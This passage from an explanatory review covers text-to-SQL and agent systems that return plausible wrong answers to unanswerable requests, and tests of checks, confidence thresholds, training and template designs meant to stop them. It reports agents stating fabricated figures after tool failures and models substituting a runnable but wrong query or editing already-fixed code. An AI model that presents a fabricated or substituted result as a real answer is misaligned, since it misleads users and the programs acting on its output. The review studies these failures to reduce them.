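The closest match to the attendance query came from a service that lists cars for sale. Its documentation gave two options for a car's condition, used or new. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested used ones in all 23 calls, and the service returned 21 ordinary-looking results. The service would have accepted `cpo`, but the documentation didn't mention it. With the documented options, no call could express the request, so the models wrote the nearest one that could run.

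Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their automatic test couldn't detect it because the call was valid and the service applied the condition. Only someone who knew what the user had asked for could see that the condition was wrong.

### When another program reads the result

A person who sees 640 might remember that the hall is bigger than that. A program won't, unless someone has built in a check.

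Suppose a ticketing script requests the average capacity of a hall and uses the result as its sales limit. The script accepts any positive number, so when it receives 640, it stops selling tickets with 360 seats empty. A warning in the model's notes wouldn't help, because the script reads only the number and no person reads the notes.

A zero can do more harm when software acts on it than when a person reads it. One query in PremiseSQL counted serious allergies by searching for the words "serious" and "severe". If a hospital system showed a warning only when that count was above zero, it would show none for a patient whose record just says "allergy to nuts". A doctor reading "0 serious allergies" could at least check the record.

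A program can catch a null more easily than a person can, since a strict program can stop when a number is missing. Many programs are less strict, and some convert null to 0. In SQL, a condition such as `total < 1000` is neither true nor false when `total` is null, so a filter with that condition drops the row without a warning.

The error also becomes harder to trace once a program saves the value. If 640 goes into a column called `average_capacity`, the next question about capacity looks answerable because it has a matching column. A model could then write a correct query and return the same wrong number.

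Agents are a mixed case because they read results like people and then act on them like programs. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with files, databases and web services, and deliberately made some of the tools fail. When a tool denied access, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, compared with 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent that received half of the rows gave a company's total revenue as $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

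To check that the returned data made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what came back. Models fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received an empty result and 16.0% when they received an explicit denial. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated almost as often after a denial (33%) as after partial data (37%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial.

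In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agents repeated the call at most once. Telling them never to fabricate values helped after explicit errors but not after partial data, probably because they hadn't realised that anything was missing. As in the study by Sethi and colleagues, the tasks had correct answers, so the percentages don't carry over to unanswerable requests, though in both cases the result looks complete.

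### How many displayed answers could be affected

Researchers can set the share of unanswerable questions in an experiment, but in a product that share depends on what users ask. Wang and colleagues are often cited for the finding that about 20% of real questions to a text-to-SQL product are problematic. They do state this in their introduction, but the details are less clear.

The study collected around 3,000 questions on which the product had failed, covering more than 30 tables from education, finance, government and other fields. Nearly 20% of the questions were problematic. Of these, 55% were ambiguous and 45% were unanswerable, so unanswerable questions made up about 9% of the total. Two thirds of the unanswerable questions asked for a missing column.

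If the total is the 3,000 failed questions, as the description suggests, the share among all questions is probably lower. For instance, if the product failed on a third of all questions, including every unanswerable one, the share would be 3%. But Wang and colleagues don't explain how they identified failed questions. If they relied on users' complaints, the log would leave out the cases that matter here, in which nobody questioned a believable wrong answer.

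The researchers estimated that about 95% of the problematic questions were unintentional, often because the user hadn't read the table carefully. They also found that 90% could be corrected by showing the user an explanation of the problem. For a missing column, the correction was presumably to ask for something the table did contain.

The share of unanswerable questions matters because refusals don't appear among the displayed answers. Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, a the share of those that get a query, and b the share of answerable questions that get one. If every query runs and the software displays the result, the share of displayed answers that rest on an unanswerable question is

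ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

Suppose that 20% of questions are unanswerable, and that the model writes a query for 80% of those and for 99% of the answerable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, 160 of the 200 unanswerable ones get a query, as do 792 of the 800 answerable ones. The software therefore displays 952 answers, and 160 of them, or about 17%, are answers to unanswerable questions.

All three inputs are assumptions. The 20% figure counts every problematic question in the log study as unanswerable, which is too high according to the study's own data. The 80% is plausible for a model with an ordinary prompt, and the 99% is close to what PremiseSQL measured for sound questions. The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions, with b held at 99%.

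| Unanswerable questions | 80% of them get a query | 20% of them get a query |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 9% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

In the middle column, the share of bad answers on the screen is almost as high as the share of unanswerable questions, so this model's refusals protect users very little. These figures don't include wrong queries for answerable questions. But some queries for unanswerable questions would fail or return nothing, which would do less damage.

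### Whether people notice

A user who can see the query might catch the mistake by reading it. The little research on this covers only questions that have a correct query.

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gave 26 people, from beginners to experienced SQL users, a series of incorrect generated queries to fix. The participants produced a correct query about 56% of the time, and 30% of the time for the hard ones. Giving them a step-by-step explanation, a diagram of the query or a chatbot made no significant difference. Accuracy was between 53% and 60% with help, and 55% without it.

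Since every query was wrong, this measures how well people repair errors more than whether they notice them. One participant, though, explained that they noticed an error because the result was empty. The query for average attendance wouldn't have provided that clue.

#### Believable answers from people who know SQL

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) came closer to measuring whether people notice. They recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and gave them 12 questions from BIRD, with hints about which columns to use. Half of the participants used a commercial product based on GPT-4o, which wrote a query that they could read and edit before running it. The others wrote their own SQL.

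| | Generated queries | Handwritten queries |
|---|---|---|
| Answers submitted | 120 | 120 |
| Correct | 55 (46%) | 77 (64%) |
| Wrong, but ran and returned a plausible result | 34 (28%) | 26 (22%) |
| Wrong for another reason | 31 (26%) | 17 (14%) |

People using the product took about 31% less time per question. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), especially as the product timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 questions. Excluding that participant, accuracy with the product was 50%.

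More than a quarter of the answers from the product's users were wrong but looked fine, even though they could read SQL and could see the query. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted people called Adams, so it returned 39, a plausible number, instead of 21.

The product checked each generated query and showed users only those that could run, which may have made believable wrong answers more likely. But the people who wrote their own SQL also submitted many such answers, so the problem isn't limited to generated queries.

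In both groups, people spent longer on the questions they got wrong, so haste doesn't seem to explain the errors. Positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict a correct answer, although Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings from only 11 people.

#### Asking a model for help

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, told 16 people that a query was wrong and asked them to fix it. For most of the tasks, participants could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. They completed 32 of the 43 tasks with ChatGPT, and 23 of those solutions were correct. The other nine queries they submitted were still wrong, although they had known from the start that the original query contained an error.

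The model's ability was rarely the limiting factor. When Sullivan and colleagues gave the same tasks directly to GPT-5.4, it fixed 90% to 100% of the queries. Participants often gave it less information. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, only eight included information about the columns. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted a hint rather than a full solution.

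That habit would matter more for an unanswerable question. A model given `SELECT AVG(Attendance) FROM show;` without the schema or the original question cannot detect that the user wanted capacity, or that no column holds it, so it could correctly output that the query is fine.

A model's explanation may make errors harder to spot. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who also saw a language model's explanation relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting errors. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' final answers agreed with ChatGPT's incorrect answer in nine cases and disagreed in four. Neither study involved databases, but a chat system that confidently explains a wrong query could have a similar effect.

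People might do better or worse with unanswerable questions. A concert manager may know that nobody records the capacity of the halls and reject any answer at once. But someone who doesn't know the schema has to notice that the data is missing, and seeing a query with a real column in it gives them little reason to check. An experiment could test this by showing people the answer 640 with and without its query and counting how many object.

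### Incident records

The evidence on users and services comes from experiments and one product's log, and it includes no documented incident that clearly involves an unanswerable request.

The way existing records of AI failures are organised makes it hard to find incidents involving programs written for unanswerable requests. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The labels show whether people relied on an AI system without adequate checks, but not whether the request had a correct answer.

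An organisation might find out that the number was wrong and still not recognise such an incident. Someone would also have to recover the query and realise that no other query would have been right. If no one recovered the query, the organisation would probably record the incident as a reporting error.

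## Tests of ways to stop the wrong answer, and what they cost

Developers can try to stop a wrong answer before the model has written a program, by adding a warning to the prompt, using the LatentRefusal probe or rescaling attention weights. They can also check the finished query, have the system refuse when the model seems unsure, train the model to decline unanswerable requests, or limit the system to a fixed list of questions. All of these methods can block correct answers as well as wrong ones.

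Most of the tests below use questions that have a correct query, so they measure how well a method catches wrong programs in general. Only a few include unanswerable requests.

### Checking the finished query

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, compared three checks for generated SQL queries. Each check receives the question, the schema and the generated query, but no reference query. All three use Gemini 2.5 Pro in a fresh conversation, so the reasoning behind the query can't influence the verdict.

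- **Direct critique.** The model judges whether the query answers the question. This is the error detector from TrustSQL.
- **Round trip.** One call translates the query back into a question without seeing the original. Another call compares the two questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the check rejects the query if the score is below 4.
- **Synthetic execution.** The model invents a tiny database with the real schema, along with the right answer to the user's question on that data. The software runs the query on the invented data and rejects it if the result is different.

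A strong text-to-SQL system wrote the queries for questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller set built on databases from data-science competitions. The table shows the results converted to answers per 1,000 questions. The time for the combination is calculated as if the checks run one after another.

| Check | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers shown | Model calls | Time per query |
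|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 730 | 0 | 0 s |
| Direct critique | 211 | 684 | 1 | 8 s |
| Round trip | 191 | 634 | 2 | 41 s |
| Synthetic execution | 148 | 574 | 2 | 51 s |
| All three must accept | 100 | 492 | 5 | 101 s |

Together, the three checks stop 170 of the 270 wrong answers but also 238 correct ones, raising the accuracy of the displayed answers from 73% to 83%. A perfect check could reach the same accuracy by rejecting about 122 queries, all of them wrong. Using all three checks is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good (238/170). For direct critique alone, the threshold is about 0.8 because it rejects few correct queries, but it also misses more than three quarters of the wrong ones.

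These numbers probably understate how well the checks work, because some of the benchmarks' reference queries are wrong. One reference query, for a question about fires in North Carolina, filtered on New York. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found problems with 63 of them. They estimate that synthetic execution rejects about 4% of correct queries, not 17%, and misses about 41% of wrong ones, not 60%. These estimates rest on small samples that the researchers judged themselves.

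None of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, so it isn't clear how the checks would handle a query like `SELECT AVG(Attendance) FROM show;`. The round trip would presumably produce "What is the average attendance at the shows?", and the result would depend on whether the comparing model treated the missing word "capacity" as a significant difference. Synthetic execution has a more basic problem, because the invented database must follow the real schema, which has no column for a hall's capacity. The model might put capacities in the `Attendance` column, and the query would then return the expected answer and pass. Direct critique has already failed on this example in TrustSQL, where GPT-4o accepted the query.

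#### Why an empty result is a poor sign

In *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability*, Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested a round-trip check on unanswerable questions. GPT-4 writes a knowledge-graph query, and the system checks it and sends any problems back for another attempt, up to four times. Some checks catch definite mistakes, such as a syntax error or an invented relation. The researchers call the others weak because a correct query can fail them. Weak checks include the round-trip check, which compares the original question with a back-translation of the query, and one that flags an empty result.

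In about 100 cases that the researchers examined by hand, the question comparison was right 93.6% of the time and the empty-result check 67.8%. For about a quarter of the questions, a valid query correctly returned nothing because the graph lacked the relevant facts, so rejecting empty results means rejecting correct queries. The check also misses substitute programs that return rows, as they often do.

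If no query passes every check, the system accepts a non-empty result that several attempts returned. If there is no such result, it accepts a query that returned an empty result, and if there is none, it declines to answer. Ordinary majority voting would always return the most common answer, even if few attempts supported it.

The table shows how the system performed when the researchers removed or replaced parts of it. The test had 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and the figures are the percentage of questions that got the right query or the right refusal.

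| System | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46% | 62% |
| Without the question comparison | 38% | 10% |
| Without the checks on the result | 44% | 62% |
| With ordinary voting | 52% | 36% |

The question comparison clearly mattered most, and the checks on the result made almost no difference. Ordinary voting did better than the system on answerable questions but much worse on unanswerable ones, so the system lost some correct queries by declining to answer.

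The full system also had a less obvious drawback. Sawhney and colleagues compared it with a version without the repair loop whose prompt allowed for unanswerable questions. On their version of GrailQAbility, the loop raised correct refusals of "no knowledge" questions from 30.9% to 70.9%. But on "no answer" questions, where the right output is a query with an empty result, the score fell from 49.4% to 36.5%. The loop may have pushed the model away from correct queries because they returned nothing.

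#### Checking a query against an ontology

A program can also check a query without calling a model, by testing whether the names in the query fit together under the ontology's rules. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) gives three invented examples about Dublin.

- For "When was Dublin founded?", the model looks up Dublin's birth date. The ontology allows birth dates only for people, so the check catches the error.
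- For "What is the population of Dublin?", the model writes the right query, but the ontology's authors forgot to list the population relation. The check raises a false alarm.
- For "Who founded Dublin?", the model looks up people born in Dublin. Every name fits the rules, so the check passes a wrong answer.

The query about Dublin's founder is a substitute program, and a check that never considers the question can't catch it.

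Orzechowski and colleagues tested such checks on seven recent models answering questions about UniProt, a large public database of proteins. One ontology was UniProt's own, and another was an automatic summary of patterns in its data. For comparison, they flagged empty results and had each model judge its own answers after reading the question, query and results. They also tested the same checks on correct queries they had deliberately broken.

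| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Deliberate faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% |
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% |
| Ontology from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% |
| Model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 98% or more |

The empty-result check catches most deliberately introduced faults but almost none of the models' own mistakes. A query broken at random usually returns nothing, while the models' wrong queries almost always returned believable results. A developer who tested a check only on artificial errors would greatly overestimate how well it works.

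The published ontology was little better than chance at identifying wrong answers. Of the answers it flagged, 17.1% were wrong, compared with 15.5% of all answers. Many false alarms came from relations that appear in the data but not in the ontology. On a private graph, the published ontology flagged about 70% of the correct answers from two of the models.

Checks against the published ontology and the one derived from the data also caught none of the 245 faults that changed a query's meaning but left its structure sound, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum. A model acting as judge received 41 of these faults and caught them all.

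The judge also flagged more correct answers than wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers like these, about 155 would be wrong. Refusing whatever the judge flagged would stop about 62 wrong answers and 137 correct ones. Giving the agents a second attempt instead was no better, since they fixed 40 wrong answers and spoiled 83 correct ones.

The same check is more useful when the model is often wrong. On a set of harder questions written by people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 11.8% right. Its judge flagged 53.2% of the wrong answers and 8.3% of the correct ones, so nearly all refusals based on those flags would have been justified. The check would also be useful in a system that receives many unanswerable requests, provided the judge can recognise them.

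### Refusing when the model is unsure

A cheaper approach uses the probabilities that the model produces anyway. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, scored each query by its least certain token. Uncertainty at a token is its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible next token v

The query's score is the highest entropy, H, at any position. Suppose the model has written `AVG(` and gives `Attendance` a probability of 0.98 and one other column 0.02. The entropy there is about 0.10. If the model gave each column 0.5, the entropy would be 0.69, and a system might reject the query.

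The researchers tested this with two sizes of T5, two versions of Llama 3 and a system based on GPT-4, all now old models. The GPT-4 system didn't provide full probabilities, so they used the average log-probability of its tokens instead. An entry in the EHRSQL 2024 shared task, a competition on reliable text-to-SQL for hospital records, had used a similar score.

The best method tested for separating high scores from low ones caught 79.8% of the errors, but 36.4% of the queries it rejected were correct. When the test questions differed a lot from the training questions, such as by using new databases, the system returned a correct query for only one or two requests in five.

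The results were better on EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, some of them unanswerable. With some models, only 10% of the rejected queries were correct. Somov and Tutubalina found that the method was more likely to catch a query for an unanswerable question than a wrong query for an answerable one.

This is encouraging, but the researchers describe the unanswerable questions as irrelevant, and a question that closely resembles answerable ones may be harder to catch. Ferguson and colleagues found that confidence is a weak signal for such requests. For example, a model that takes "attendance capacity" to mean attendance may assign a high probability to every token.

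Constrained decoding can also make the entropy score misleading. If the mask leaves only one permitted column, the entropy after masking is zero, however unsure the model was. A developer who combines the two methods should therefore calculate entropy from the model's probabilities before masking.

#### A threshold that limits wrong answers

Any confidence score needs a threshold below which the system declines. Conformal abstention is a way to choose one so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a chosen limit, α. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested a simple version. (This is a different Liu from the one behind SABEval.)

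For each question, the model writes 50 queries. The software groups the queries that return the same result, and the confidence score is the share in the largest group. If 40 of the 50 agree, the score is 0.8. To set the threshold, a developer needs n questions for which somebody has determined whether the system's answer is right. Let w(λ) be the number of wrong answers the system would give if it answered only questions with a score of at least λ. The developer picks the lowest λ for which

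(w(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 254 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the system may give at most 24 wrong answers on those questions, since (24 + 1)/(254 + 1) is just under 0.10. If future questions come from the same source, the chance that the next one gets a wrong answer is then at most 10%, averaged over possible sets of calibration questions.

The guaranteed 10% limit on wrong answers is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half of the questions, up to 20% of the answers it gives could be wrong. The guarantee also requires the calibration questions to resemble the users' questions, so a developer who calibrates only on answerable questions gets no guarantee for a product in which some requests have no correct query.

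The guarantee also depends on what counts as "wrong". Liu and colleagues calibrated four text-to-SQL models on 508 questions from a version of Spider, using the common method of comparing query results on the benchmark's own database. Queries that aren't equivalent can return the same results there by accident, so the researchers repeated the comparison on many altered copies of each database, where such coincidences are less likely. For two of the models, two SQL experts also judged the answers.

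| Model | Wrong on the benchmark's database | Wrong on the altered copies | Wrong according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

The nominal limit was 10% in every case. The expert figures come from one run per model and the others are averages of three runs, but the gap between them is too large for this difference to affect the conclusion much. A developer who relied on the benchmark's database would have believed the system was within its limit, while experts would have found nearly twice as many errors.

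The stricter comparison wasn't reliable either. The experts judged that only about 36% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of those it accepted were wrong too. Faulty reference queries were part of the reason, and the researchers estimate that 17.5% of the questions had one. A company that wants a real limit on errors probably needs people who know its data to label a sample of its own users' questions.

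#### When every attempt agrees

A score based on agreement relies on wrong answers varying, but *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows that they often don't. Four models each made five attempts to fix each of 50 bugs in well-known Python projects, and the projects' tests determined whether each fix worked.

| Model | Bugs fixed, average over runs | Bugs with five submitted fixes, all wrong |
|---|---|---|
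| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 |

A model can fail the same way every time even when a right answer exists. For one of these bugs, the fix was to remove a conversion that altered the user's data, but in all five attempts Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future. All of these bugs had a known fix, so they don't test how models handle unanswerable requests.

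Mehta found that the five wrong fixes for a bug were much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs. Some of that similarity is expected, because any two attempts at the same bug will share some code. The stronger evidence is that, for most bugs, either all five runs succeeded or none did, so repeating a task gave little extra information about whether the model had understood it.

For a question about attendance capacity, all 50 sampled queries could average `Attendance`. The confidence score would then be 1, the highest possible, so any threshold that rejected this query would reject every other query too.

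Mehta also ran a test closer to an unanswerable request. Mehta fixed ten of the bugs in advance but still gave the agents the original bug reports, so the right response was to change nothing. The four models edited the code anyway in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 was the only one that often submitted an empty change, doing so in 40% of runs.

Mehta told the agents to explain the bug and their plan before editing, but this didn't help with the ordinary bugs. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. An agent that has already misunderstood the bug may simply describe its misunderstanding in the explanation.

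### Training the model to decline

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data works when the developer has enough of them. Retraining taught the knowledge-graph systems in GrailQAbility to decline most such questions, and similar training made small NVIDIA models better at refusing unsuitable tools. Accuracy on answerable requests usually fell by a few points.

It is less clear how well this carries over to a new subject. After full training on GrailQAbility, RetinaQA got at least 75% of both answerable and unanswerable questions right. Sawhney and colleagues tried it with only 100 examples from that benchmark, half of them unanswerable, plus answerable questions from another dataset. It still correctly declined 79.4% of "no knowledge" questions, but produced the right query for only 26.0% of answerable ones. Some of those failures may be wrong queries rather than refusals, but in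 either case the high refusal score is little evidence that the system is useful.

A similar doubt applies to filters that sort questions before a query is written. As Alrashed and colleagues point out, TrustSQL's trained systems learned from one part of each benchmark and were scored on another. This is standard practice, but it probably taught them what that benchmark's answerable questions look like. A company's users may ask quite different unanswerable questions.

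There is less evidence on rewarding abstention during training. The drop in abstention during Tülu 3's last training stage suggests that rewards matter, but it doesn't show how much a reward for justified refusals would help, or how many correct answers it would prevent. The reward would also need reliable labels. If the training software accepted any query whose result matched the expected one on a single database, it would reward some substitute programs.

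### Limiting the system to known questions

The methods above let a model write almost any query and then try to stop the bad ones. A system can instead answer only a fixed list of questions and decline everything else. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) traces this idea to Popescu and colleagues, who in 2003 defined a class of "semantically tractable" questions. Their system could guarantee a correct answer to these questions and refused all others.

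Wu adds a language model but doesn't let it write the query. The paper describes a tool for sales staff that Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024, which was in use for about two years. It worked like this:

1. The system picks out what the user has specified, such as a product, a measure and a city. A language model phrases questions about anything missing.
2. Fixed code looks for a match in a list of a few thousand question templates. For each template, someone who knows the data has already chosen the table, columns and calculation.
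3. The system restates the matched question in ordinary words, and the user confirms it.
4. Fixed code turns the confirmed question into SQL, and the database computes the value.
5. The system puts the value into a sentence.

If nothing matches, the system has no query to run. Wu calls this structural abstention because the system can refuse without estimating its own confidence.

The design can also catch requests that sound reasonable but have no single correct answer. In one example, a user asks for sales at premium-tier stores and standard authorized stores in a city. Some stores belong to both groups, so adding the two totals would count their sales twice. The system prompts the user to choose one group at a time, whereas a model writing its own SQL might add the totals and return a believable number.

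For the orchestra database, the list might have a template for average attendance but none for capacity. If a user asked for the average attendance capacity, the system could offer the nearest question it can answer: "Are you asking for the average attendance at the shows?" A careful user would notice the difference and say no, but a user in a hurry might say yes and receive the average attendance, 640.

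Wu acknowledges that users may confirm the restated question carelessly, but doesn't report how often they do. The restated question is easier to check than SQL, but step-by-step explanations of wrong queries didn't significantly help the people in the study by Ning and colleagues. If a template contains a mistake, every user who asks the question it answers gets the same wrong number until someone corrects it.

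The main drawback is that the system must decline any question that nobody has written a template for, even if the database holds the answer. Wu recommends the design only when users can't check the query themselves, they keep asking the same kinds of question, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. These conditions describe sales reporting well, but not open-ended research.

The size of the loss of coverage at Apple is unknown. Wu leaves out all figures for accuracy, speed and use because of the paper's limits on disclosure, and the team never measured how often the system answered, asked for more details or offered other questions instead. The case for the design therefore rests only on how it works.

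By the end of the project, the team was replacing the template system with an agent that looks up names with tools and writes its own SQL. The template system's protection came from the fixed link between a confirmed question and its query, which the agent lacks. Comparing the designs, Wu describes the agent's failure mode as a "fluent wrong answer". Wu sees the change as consistent with the original principle because the database still does the arithmetic, but a database also did the arithmetic that produced 640.
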